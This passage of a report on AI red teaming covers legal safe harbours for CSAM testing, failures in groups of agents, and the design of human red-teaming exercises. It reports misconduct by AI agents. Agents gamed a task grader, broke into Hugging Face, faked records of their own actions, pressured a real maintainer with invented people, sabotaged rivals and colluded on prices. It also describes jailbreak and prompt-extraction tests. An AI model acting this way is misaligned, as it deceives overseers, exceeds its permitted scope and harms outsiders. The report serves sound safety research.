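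The IWF said the measure "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further. One limit is that the measure allows testing but does not require companies to do it.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, but that did not authorise anyone to start testing. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the Act describes the defence as a power to permit testing. In July, the law firm DWF wrote in *Crime and Policing Act* that parts of the Act still depended on further regulations. A group should assume that the old criminal law applies in full until it has its own authorisation under regulations that are in force.

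### American proposals

No federal law in the United States protects people who test models for CSAM. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that they would do more testing if they could, but that "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Some companies do test. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's in-house experts look for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how they do this legally.

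Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour from prosecution, which would go further than a company's promise not to sue or ban a researcher. A public letter from the Justice Department would be quicker. In 2022 the department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it could do something similar here, though a later administration could withdraw the policy. The department could also make private agreements with companies, but it would have to negotiate each one separately.

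OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that states create a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM. Testers would still be exposed to federal charges, as they are under the Arkansas exemption.

Two bills in Congress deal with related problems. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to remove known CSAM from their training data. The bill would also protect companies that followed the guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. It does not address what testers may get a model to produce. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved companies that store CSAM for the police, and BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) page shows that it moved from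 one chamber to the other in May 2026. Its progress suggests that Congress may accept a narrow exemption, at least for organisations that already work with the police.

Pfefferkorn has met resistance to a safe harbour from people who think it would help large technology companies that should be punished. The objection is understandable, but a safe harbour for testing need not excuse a company for releasing a model it knows is unsafe.

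### The Grok case

Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people on a large scale. In Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*, a discussion of who might be liable, one speaker thought companies face a clearer legal risk over images than over chatbot text. Section 230, the US law that shields websites from many claims over their users' posts, does not protect them from federal criminal charges.

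Pfefferkorn responded in The New York Times that xAI should have done more to prevent such images, including by testing rigorously, but that current law deters companies from doing so (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). She called for immediate hearings in Congress and a safe harbour for testing, according to Newser.

Fear of prosecution explains a lack of tests on images of children much better than a lack of tests on images of adults. xAI could have asked adult volunteers for permission to alter their photos and checked whether Grok would undress them. An outside group could probably have run the same test on the public product, although it might have broken xAI's terms of use. Grok cannot determine whether the person in a photo has consented, so a volunteer's photo is a fair substitute for a stranger's. If Grok had complied half the time,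 just five independent attempts would have had a 97% chance of revealing the fault.

Such a test could not have predicted how many people would use Grok this way, since that depended on how easily users could find the feature and copy one another. It also could not have shown what Grok would do with a photo of a child. But a finding that Grok would undress adults in photos without checking consent would have been a strong reason to delay the feature while a legally authorized tester examined the risk to children.

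Outsiders had little way of knowing what xAI had tested. Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation on 14 widely used image and video generators. Five, including xAI's Grok Imagine, had no model card (a document much like a system card). Among the other nine, only the model cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and CSAM. The researchers point out that a company may have safeguards it does not describe.

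Once such images are public, outside groups can estimate how common they are without making any more. They can take a random sample of posted images and have people grade them. If 200 of 10,000 are sexualised, the share is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points, and multiplying it by the number of images posted gives an estimate of the total. The estimate would miss images that users kept private. Graders would also have to guess ages, and could not lawfully keep a copy of anything that turned out to be CSAM. A group should therefore agree on a procedure with a hotline before it collects the sample.

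The UK has since created an offence of making or distributing "nudification tools", which Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes as AI tools designed to generate fake intimate images. The offence probably would not cover Grok, because Grok is a general chatbot that people misused.

### Testing without making illegal images

**Checks of training data** can show whether a developer trained a model on known CSAM. Developers compare the data with hashes from hotlines and use software to look for images that no hotline has recorded. Independent groups have no access to the hashes and usually can't check a company's private data, but they can press companies to disclose whether they did these checks.

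Training data free of CSAM does not prove that a model is safe, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and pornography of adults may be able to produce CSAM even if it was never trained on any. Thorn therefore recommends keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this works. They compared more than 20 automatic ways to find children in a dataset, and the best found 94% of them. In a dataset with 50 million pictures of children, that would leave 3 million. The researchers then trained models on filtered data and used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. The filtered models were still highly likely to produce an image of a child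 wearing glasses within 12 attempts. Filtering had some effect, because the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But it gave no protection against someone who could retrain the model, as anyone can when a model is openly published.

Neutral stand-ins like this one are the best option for academic labs, because anyone can repeat the experiment lawfully. Kale and colleagues trained small models on pictures of people with a certain hair colour and pictures of people wearing glasses, but no picture showed both features. With 750 pictures of glasses in the training data, about 0.1% of the generated images combined the two, and with 1,000 pictures, 1.5% did. When the researchers steered a model towards the combination, it succeeded about 9% of the time with only 64 pictures of glasses and 27% of the time with 250. A model's default output is therefore a poor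 guide to what a determined user can get from it.

Tests with stand-ins can show that a defence is weak in principle, but they can't provide a failure rate for a real product. They may overstate the rate, because a company may have a separate filter that blocks sexual content but not glasses. They may also understate it, because offenders work together to get round safeguards, and researchers who study glasses will not discover everything offenders try. Tests with adult volunteers are closer to the real harm. They can show whether a product will sexualise a real person, but not whether it would refuse if that person were a child.

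**Tests of refusals** measure the filter instead of the image generator. The company disconnects the generator, so a request that gets past the filter produces no image. If the filter stops 3,000 out of 3,000 requests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, provided the requests are a random sample of what people send. That condition is hard to meet, since Kale and colleagues warn that testers' prompts may not reflect how offenders behave. Companies could use their records of real attempts to build a better sample. The test also can't show what the generator would draw if a request got through. Testers should include ordinary requests, such as an illustration for a school leaflet, to check that the filter doesn't block every mention of a child.

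An outside group should not try this test on a public product. The group could end up with an illegal image if the filter failed, and the request itself might count as an attempted crime. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks states to clarify the law on attempts. Before sending any requests, the group would need legal advice and the cooperation of the company that runs the product.

**Testing through authorised hotlines** can show whether detection software recognises real abuse images, which tests on substitute material cannot. Hotlines can lawfully hold the images and give other organisations limited, secure access to build detection software. But under current US law they cannot generate CSAM to test a model. The work is also slow. When one of Thorn's detection models performs poorly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material.

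A company could combine these methods and still not know how often its product would produce CSAM under attack. Kale and colleagues suggest developing ways to inspect a model's internal workings without completing an image, but researchers have not yet explored whether this would work for CSAM.

### How wide an exemption should be

The case for a legal exemption rests mainly on that remaining gap. Offenders can try anything on a model, while the people responsible for its safety have to guess the results. An authorised tester could find a fault before release and check that the repair works.

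The main danger is that offenders could pose as testers to escape prosecution. Images could also leak, and viewing them can traumatise staff. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would make false claims easier to detect. But it would also exclude independent groups, so companies would still decide what outsiders could test and probably what they could publish.

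An exemption would also have limited benefits. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from openly published models, which offenders can retrain on their own computers, so testing Grok or ChatGPT will not stop them. Such testing could still protect the many people whose photos someone might alter with a popular app, and authorised testers could check open models before websites agree to host them.

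Others would spend the money on policing, education and victim support instead. These would help no matter which model an offender used, but they would not show whether a company's next product is safe.

The British approach of authorising named organisations looks better than either a general exemption for good faith or one limited to company staff. A general exemption would leave courts to work out a tester's motives after the images existed. Authorisations should be few, and should require isolated computers, a complete log, prompt deletion and inspections by someone other than the company under test. Testers should never use photos of real children. They should have a guaranteed right to publish the number of failures without the images or prompts, because ministers who want to attract AI companies might otherwise prefer testers who keep their findings private. For images of adults, most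 groups can begin with volunteers without waiting for a new law.

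## Harm caused by many agents acting together

Most red teaming tests one model with one person or on one task. Gray Swan's public competitions, for example, had people attack agents one at a time. But companies now run thousands of agents at once, and some of these agents can exchange messages, share files or compete for the same resources. A group of agents can cause harm that none of them would cause alone, and the people harmed may never have used the system.

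### Why tests of single agents say little about groups

Testing agents one at a time can miss errors that accumulate when they work together. Suppose each agent in a chain independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, and no later agent checks its work. A test of one agent would find it 99% reliable, but in a chain of 50 agents, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Copies of the same model also tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and practically never more than 30. If they all react the same way to the same trigger, usually none will fail, but one time in 100 all 1,000 will. Testing a single agent would give a 1% failure rate in both cases.

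Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of this uniformity. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their copy of the code. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited system flooded it with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

Groups of agents can also make worse decisions than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so testing agents individually would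 have missed the problem. Anthropic tested only its own models, and no outside group appears to have repeated the tests.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. He cites an espionage campaign that a hacking group ran with several Claude agents, in which the harm was visible only in their combined work. He found tests of groups in very few system cards by August 2026. The only examples were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses, and some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

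### The main ways groups fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either model would have driven correctly where its rule applied, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers gave the models conflicting rules, the experiment shows how such a failure can arise but not how common it is.

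**Conflict** happens when agents with different goals reach a worse result than one they could all have accepted. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Some agents disabled the others' accounts and sabotaged their work. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, so the final result can hide earlier conflict.

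**Collusion** is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's public prices to the penny. Honest competitors match prices too, so testers should also check whether prices stay above the level that competition would produce.

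Fixing one of these failures can cause another. Anderson reports that Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behavior partly to training Claude to resist hostile agents.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. The examples here are invented:

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
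| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may mislead one another | A seller's agent hides a fault from a buyer's agent |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link changes the whole group | A hundred delivery agents copy one wrong address |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Customers keep choosing the agent that bluffs |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two buying agents keep outbidding each other |
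| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot undo them | A good deal collapses because neither side can guarantee payment |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several narrow tools together design something dangerous |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | One hijacked agent misleads the rest |

### The attack on Hugging Face

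In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account.

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of these agents found a way to leave messages for others on one of the company's internal systems.

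Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. Much of the traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the tasks. Agents divided up the work, and one of them sent roughly 10% of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

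The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. They spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never switched on. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they also mentioned helping their "peers". About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off.

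It is less clear how much the group changed its members' behavior. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic's experiments suggest that working together does not always help. A coordinated group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 software flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computing.

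Anderson reports that OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. If so, other developers that train agents this way should look for the same behaviour.

### Three investigators and six days

The three outside investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The extra visits gave them much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could not estimate what share of agents had stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

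To check for missing records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many of those transcripts had gaps. Any group that receives company logs could do the same check.

The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They produced over a thousand pages, and METR describes the agents as "often-unreliable" and much worse than human researchers at this work. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make misconduct look milder. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators, though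 METR noticed no case of this. The counts of messages and agents therefore deserve more confidence than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

Some of the evidence was also false, since at least 96 transcripts contained faked records of the agent's own actions. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

The investigators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, though METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its editing decisions.

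The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of the root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that one of its own tests had reached real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

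These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this again, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Also, most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse. It seems not to have counted as harm the time taken from the maintainer, who had never agreed to be part of a test, or the stress of being pressured by fake people.

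AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the models' cyber filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, much as in OpenAI's test. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI does not know whether the agents, in their reasoning, treated the people they contacted as real or as part of a fictional exercise. It found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

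### Academic red teaming of agent groups

In a university exercise described in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Four agents ran the openly published model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to a chat server.

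The paper presents 11 cases of notable behaviour, most of them failures, and five in which the agents resisted. One agent gave a stranger 124 of its owner's email records. After a researcher tampered with that agent's rules, it passed them on to another agent unprompted. In a follow-up test, a researcher got it to email all its contacts a false accusation about a named person, and within minutes several people wrote to ask about the accusation. But one agent refused more than 14 versions of the same attack. In another case, an agent warned a second one about a suspicious request, and the two agreed on a shared safety policy.

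The exercise cannot provide failure rates, because the researchers wanted to show that these faults exist and did not record every failed attempt. People also had to start most of the agents' actions, partly because the software that let the agents work alone kept breaking. Anthropic's experiments have proper counts but cover fewer kinds of failure. A university could use a loose exercise like Shapira's to discover failures, then measure the worst ones in controlled trials. Automation may help with known attacks. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains a model to extract agents' hidden instructions, a goal that is easy to check.

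### What a university can test, and what needs company logs

A university could run controlled trials with openly published models on computers that have no internet connection. It could invent a company in which ten agents share email, a calendar and a budget. Researchers could measure how errors spread by giving one agent a wrong delivery date and counting how many others act on it. They could study collusion by having agents from rival invented firms bid for a contract, with and without a private channel between them.

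The most useful trial would test whether agents cheat more after seeing that others have cheated, a question the Hugging Face attack left open. The lab would give an agent an impossible task and decide at random whether to show it messages from other agents that have already cheated. If 5% of agents cheat without the messages and 30% cheat after seeing them, about 40 runs with the messages and 40 without would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

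When agents interact in groups, the lab should count the groups as well as the agents. Forty groups of 25 contain 1,000 agents, but if the correlation between agents in the same group is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 77 independent agents. At the same correlation, a hundred groups of ten, also 1,000 agents, would provide as much information as about 182.

These trials could not show how often deployed agents find and influence one another, whether a company's monitoring detects this, or what in the agents' training caused the behaviour. Answering those questions requires company logs and training records. A lab could train an open model to take orders from a coordinating agent and test whether it then defers more to its peers, but only OpenAI's records can show whether this happened in July. METR's later embedded pilot gives it access to some records of this kind for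 one training run.

### Do laboratory groups resemble deployed ones?

A company could fairly object that a handful of identical agents in a laboratory are nothing like the agents its customers use. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that failures in groups of agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. Simulated environments can also be too simple, as *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) says of earlier test systems.

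However, some real groups are just as uniform. The agents that attacked Hugging Face nearly all ran the same model and had similar tasks, and the same is largely true when a company runs thousands of copies of one coding agent. The objection is stronger for an open market where agents from many developers meet. A lab can partly answer it by mixing models, giving the agents different histories and checking whether the failure still appears. The lab can also use more realistic environments. DTap offers over 50 simulated ones, and its developers claim that results transfer well to real settings, though outsiders should check this.

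Laboratory tests are better for showing how a failure works and which remedies reduce it than for estimating how common it is. Reassuring results deserve particular caution. For example, Anderson cites research that found it easy to stop bad ideas spreading between agents, but he suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

### Rules for containment and consent

OpenAI and AISI both harmed or endangered outsiders while running tests. Even Shapira's agents, on their isolated machines, had effects outside the laboratory. One posted about a dispute on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, and an outside agent then put it on a list of offenders. A group should agree on the following rules before its first run:

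- **Block the internet by default.** Put copies of any software the agents need inside the test environment. If a test really needs outside access, allow only named addresses, and have someone who is not running the test approve each one.
- **Keep runs separate.** Give each run new machines and accounts, with no shared storage unless sharing is what the test is about. Leave a harmless marker in one run and check that it never turns up in another.
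- **Check the task.** Have a person or program solve it by the intended route first, and state in the instructions what is off limits. Use impossible tasks only in a fully closed environment.
- **Watch while the test runs.** AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The monitor should be able to halt every agent at once, and should use a different developer's model from the one being tested.
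- **Store logs where agents can't reach them.** The faked records in OpenAI's transcripts show why an agent's own files are not enough.
- **Use invented people and companies.** No agent should have a real stranger's name, email address or password.
- **Get consent from everyone who might receive a message,** including colleagues who are not running the study. If people must not know which messages come from agents, they can agree beforehand to receive some during a set period. Nobody can ask consent of strangers whom an agent might find online, so a test that could reach them should not go ahead.
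- **Plan for an escape.** Name one person who can stop the test without asking anyone. That person should tell affected people and platforms within a day, help to remove whatever the agents left behind, and keep the records for an outside review. AISI notified GitHub, the site where the agent had submitted its code, and worked with it to contact the users involved.

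## Recruiting, instructing and protecting testers, and grading what they find

Even when AI models write the attacks, people choose which harm to test, write the instructions and decide which replies count as failures. A group testing medical advice can get all three wrong if it includes no one with medical training.

### Whom to recruit for which harm

Security specialists are the best testers for data leaks, hijacked agents and other cases where an attacker has a specific goal. They know how real attackers work, and a program can often check whether they succeeded. They are less useful when a harmful reply looks ordinary. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that the roughly 50 experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on websites. Such a team might not notice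 that a chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose of a common medicine.

Doctors, dietitians, teachers and accountants can spot advice in their own fields that sounds sensible but is wrong. They may know little about AI, so organisers have to teach them to use the test interface and give them time to practise.

People from the group at risk know things that professionals may not. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder, for example, may recognise slang from online forums that a dietitian has never seen. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. A testing group can reduce this risk by paying these testers at the same rate as other experts and giving them a say in what the test covers. It should not recruit anyone who is still in crisis.

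Speakers of neglected languages can find faults that do not appear in English. They need to know how people really write, because users mix languages and scripts. Testers of a Thai bank's internal chatbot wrote in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of English and Thai. The bank had designed the chatbot only to explain staff benefits, but in one Thai test it named particular shares in what could pass for investment advice, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026).

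Many tests need several kinds of people. To test whether an AI system gives dangerous diet advice to Spanish-speaking teenagers, a sensible team might be two Spanish-speaking dietitians, four young adults who have recovered from eating disorders, and a programmer who can automatically repeat the most revealing conversations.

### Singapore's exercise in nine countries

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tested four models for cultural stereotypes (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, IMDA, 2025). Partner institutes helped IMDA bring together 54 experts in Singapore, whose fields included linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online over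 12 days in December.

The visitors tested in English and in one of eight other languages: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. The online exercise added Tamil.

The visiting experts helped define the harm before they tested for it. IMDA used an American benchmark to help draw up a list of nine types of bias, and asked the experts for examples in English and their own languages. The experts then voted on which types mattered most in their countries. Those from India added caste to the list. Those from Vietnam pointed out that age bias in their country tends to be against the young. The final exercise used four broad categories of bias and a fifth for bias specific to one country.

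The organisers used codenames to hide which model was which. They told testers to behave like ordinary users, not attackers, and to send no more than three prompts per attempt. Testers earned three points if they succeeded with one prompt and one point if they needed three. They earned bonus points for covering several kinds of bias or trying new approaches. The bonuses were a good way to discourage people from repeating one easy trick, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. But the three-prompt limit gave testers little chance of finding a bias that appears only in long conversations. IMDA accepted this because it wanted single prompts that it could turn into a benchmark.

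Testers flagged replies that they considered biased, and trained graders accepted or rejected each one.

| | In person, English | In person, other languages | Online, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 54 | The same 54 | 308 |
| Replies flagged | 829 | 1,380 | 3,104 |
| Replies accepted as biased | 408 | 927 | 1,887 |
| Share of flagged replies accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% | 60.8% |

IMDA reads the difference between 49.2% and 67.2% as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns that testers' language skills and other factors may have affected the result. A more basic problem is that both figures are shares of the replies testers had already flagged, so they measure how often graders agreed with testers, not how often the models failed. IMDA's staff graded the English replies and one appointed person per country graded the rest, so a Thai grader who accepted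 testers' flags too readily would make the models look worse in Thai.

The counts are somewhat better evidence. The same people found more than twice as many accepted cases in their own languages as in English, but they may have been better at writing prompts in those languages.

The results can also help organizers choose between a physical event and an online one. The visitors flagged about 41 replies each in half a day, while the online testers flagged about ten each over a much longer period. Graders accepted about 60% of the flagged replies from each group, so the online testers seem to have been no more careless.

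### Later tests in other languages

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK later ran a joint test that made languages easier to compare. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two openly published models (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

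Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than the English results, but within roughly 10% to 15% of them. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. Replies had to be relevant as well as safe to count as acceptable, so some of the low scores may reflect the models' poor Telugu or Farsi rather than weak safeguards. Each result also came from a single run.

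Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get the models to violate the copyright on a T. S. Eliot poem, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each culture. Native speakers could do this better by writing new prompts than by correcting translations, although the results would be harder to compare between languages.

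Singapore's second exercise, in January 2026, avoided most disputes over what counts as harm. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal a hidden piece of text, so a program could check whether they had succeeded. Partner institutes chose testers fluent in English and a national language. Every tester had a practical training session, then spent three hours on seven challenges in English and the same seven in their own language.

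IMDA sorted the attacks into four types. For one type, the success rate per attempt was 22% in English and averaged 53% in the other languages. The rate was also higher in the other languages for two more types (59% compared with 48% in English, and 47% compared with 46%), but lower for the fourth, which exploited social and cultural norms (26% compared with 38%). IMDA concludes that protections outside English are inadequate. The first result supports this strongly, but the fourth suggests that English is not safer against every type of attack. Testers who had solved a challenge in one language may also have known what to try in the other, so organisers of similar exercises should randomise the order of the languages.

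Testing an app in one language does not reliably show how it will behave in another. Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their approach did not work as well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get data from an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, but a group that tested the app only in English would have thought it fairly secure.

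### Public exercises in the United States

Humane Intelligence also organised two American exercises in the autumn of 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the organisation, describe both in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The first was an online pilot with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.

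The second took place over three days at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online pilot and divided them into two teams. Four model owners had applied to have their systems tested. The testers also assessed whether the standards agency's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming.

Kennedy and colleagues' main design lesson is that an open online round can produce a skilled and varied team for a smaller event, and that other countries could copy the arrangement. This seems right for general testing, but a high score mostly shows that someone is good at getting round restrictions. A children's doctor who found one recipe that could kill a baby might score lower than a hobbyist who found 20 film spoilers. If the second round deals with a specialised harm, the organisers should reserve places for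 specialists whatever their scores.

Letting companies apply to take part makes access easy to arrange, but a company that suspects its product is unsafe has little reason to apply.

There is little evidence on turnout. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in the online pilot but not how many finished, so the figure is a poor guide to how much testing a similar event would produce. A few people may do most of the testing, as in Gray Swan's second competition. According to Gillespie and colleagues, more than 2,000 volunteers came to the DEF CON exercise in 2023, but each tested only briefly. Organisers should publish how many people enrolled, started and finished, along with the total hours of testing. A funder could then work out the cost per hour and see whether paying 20 people for a week would achieve more than inviting 500 volunteers.

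### How instructions change the results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* measured how much the wording of instructions matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 earlier pieces of work, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. Instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length, the range of harms they covered and whether they defined harm at all. They ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

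The researchers then chose five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. The broadest version might mention only physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the most specific one a particular poison.

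The same AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. Five openly published models received all of them, a total of 22,500. After technical failures, 20,812 usable results remained. A judge model scored each reply out of ten, and the researchers counted six or more as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
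| Broad, intermediate or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% | Assigned by the researchers |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% | Only observed |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% | Only observed |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% | Only observed |

The researchers changed only the harm and the level of detail between sets, so the differences in results are good evidence of cause and effect, at least for these models. The effect of detail depended on the harm, and no single level was best for all three harms. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

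The evidence on examples and definitions is much weaker, because the researchers did not add or remove them when rewriting the five original sets of instructions. The comparison is therefore between a few organisations' instructions, which also differ in tone, structure and advice. The effect of definitions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). A group should not drop its definitions on this evidence, especially since graders need them. Long instructions had the highest success rate in the raw results, but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for other features.

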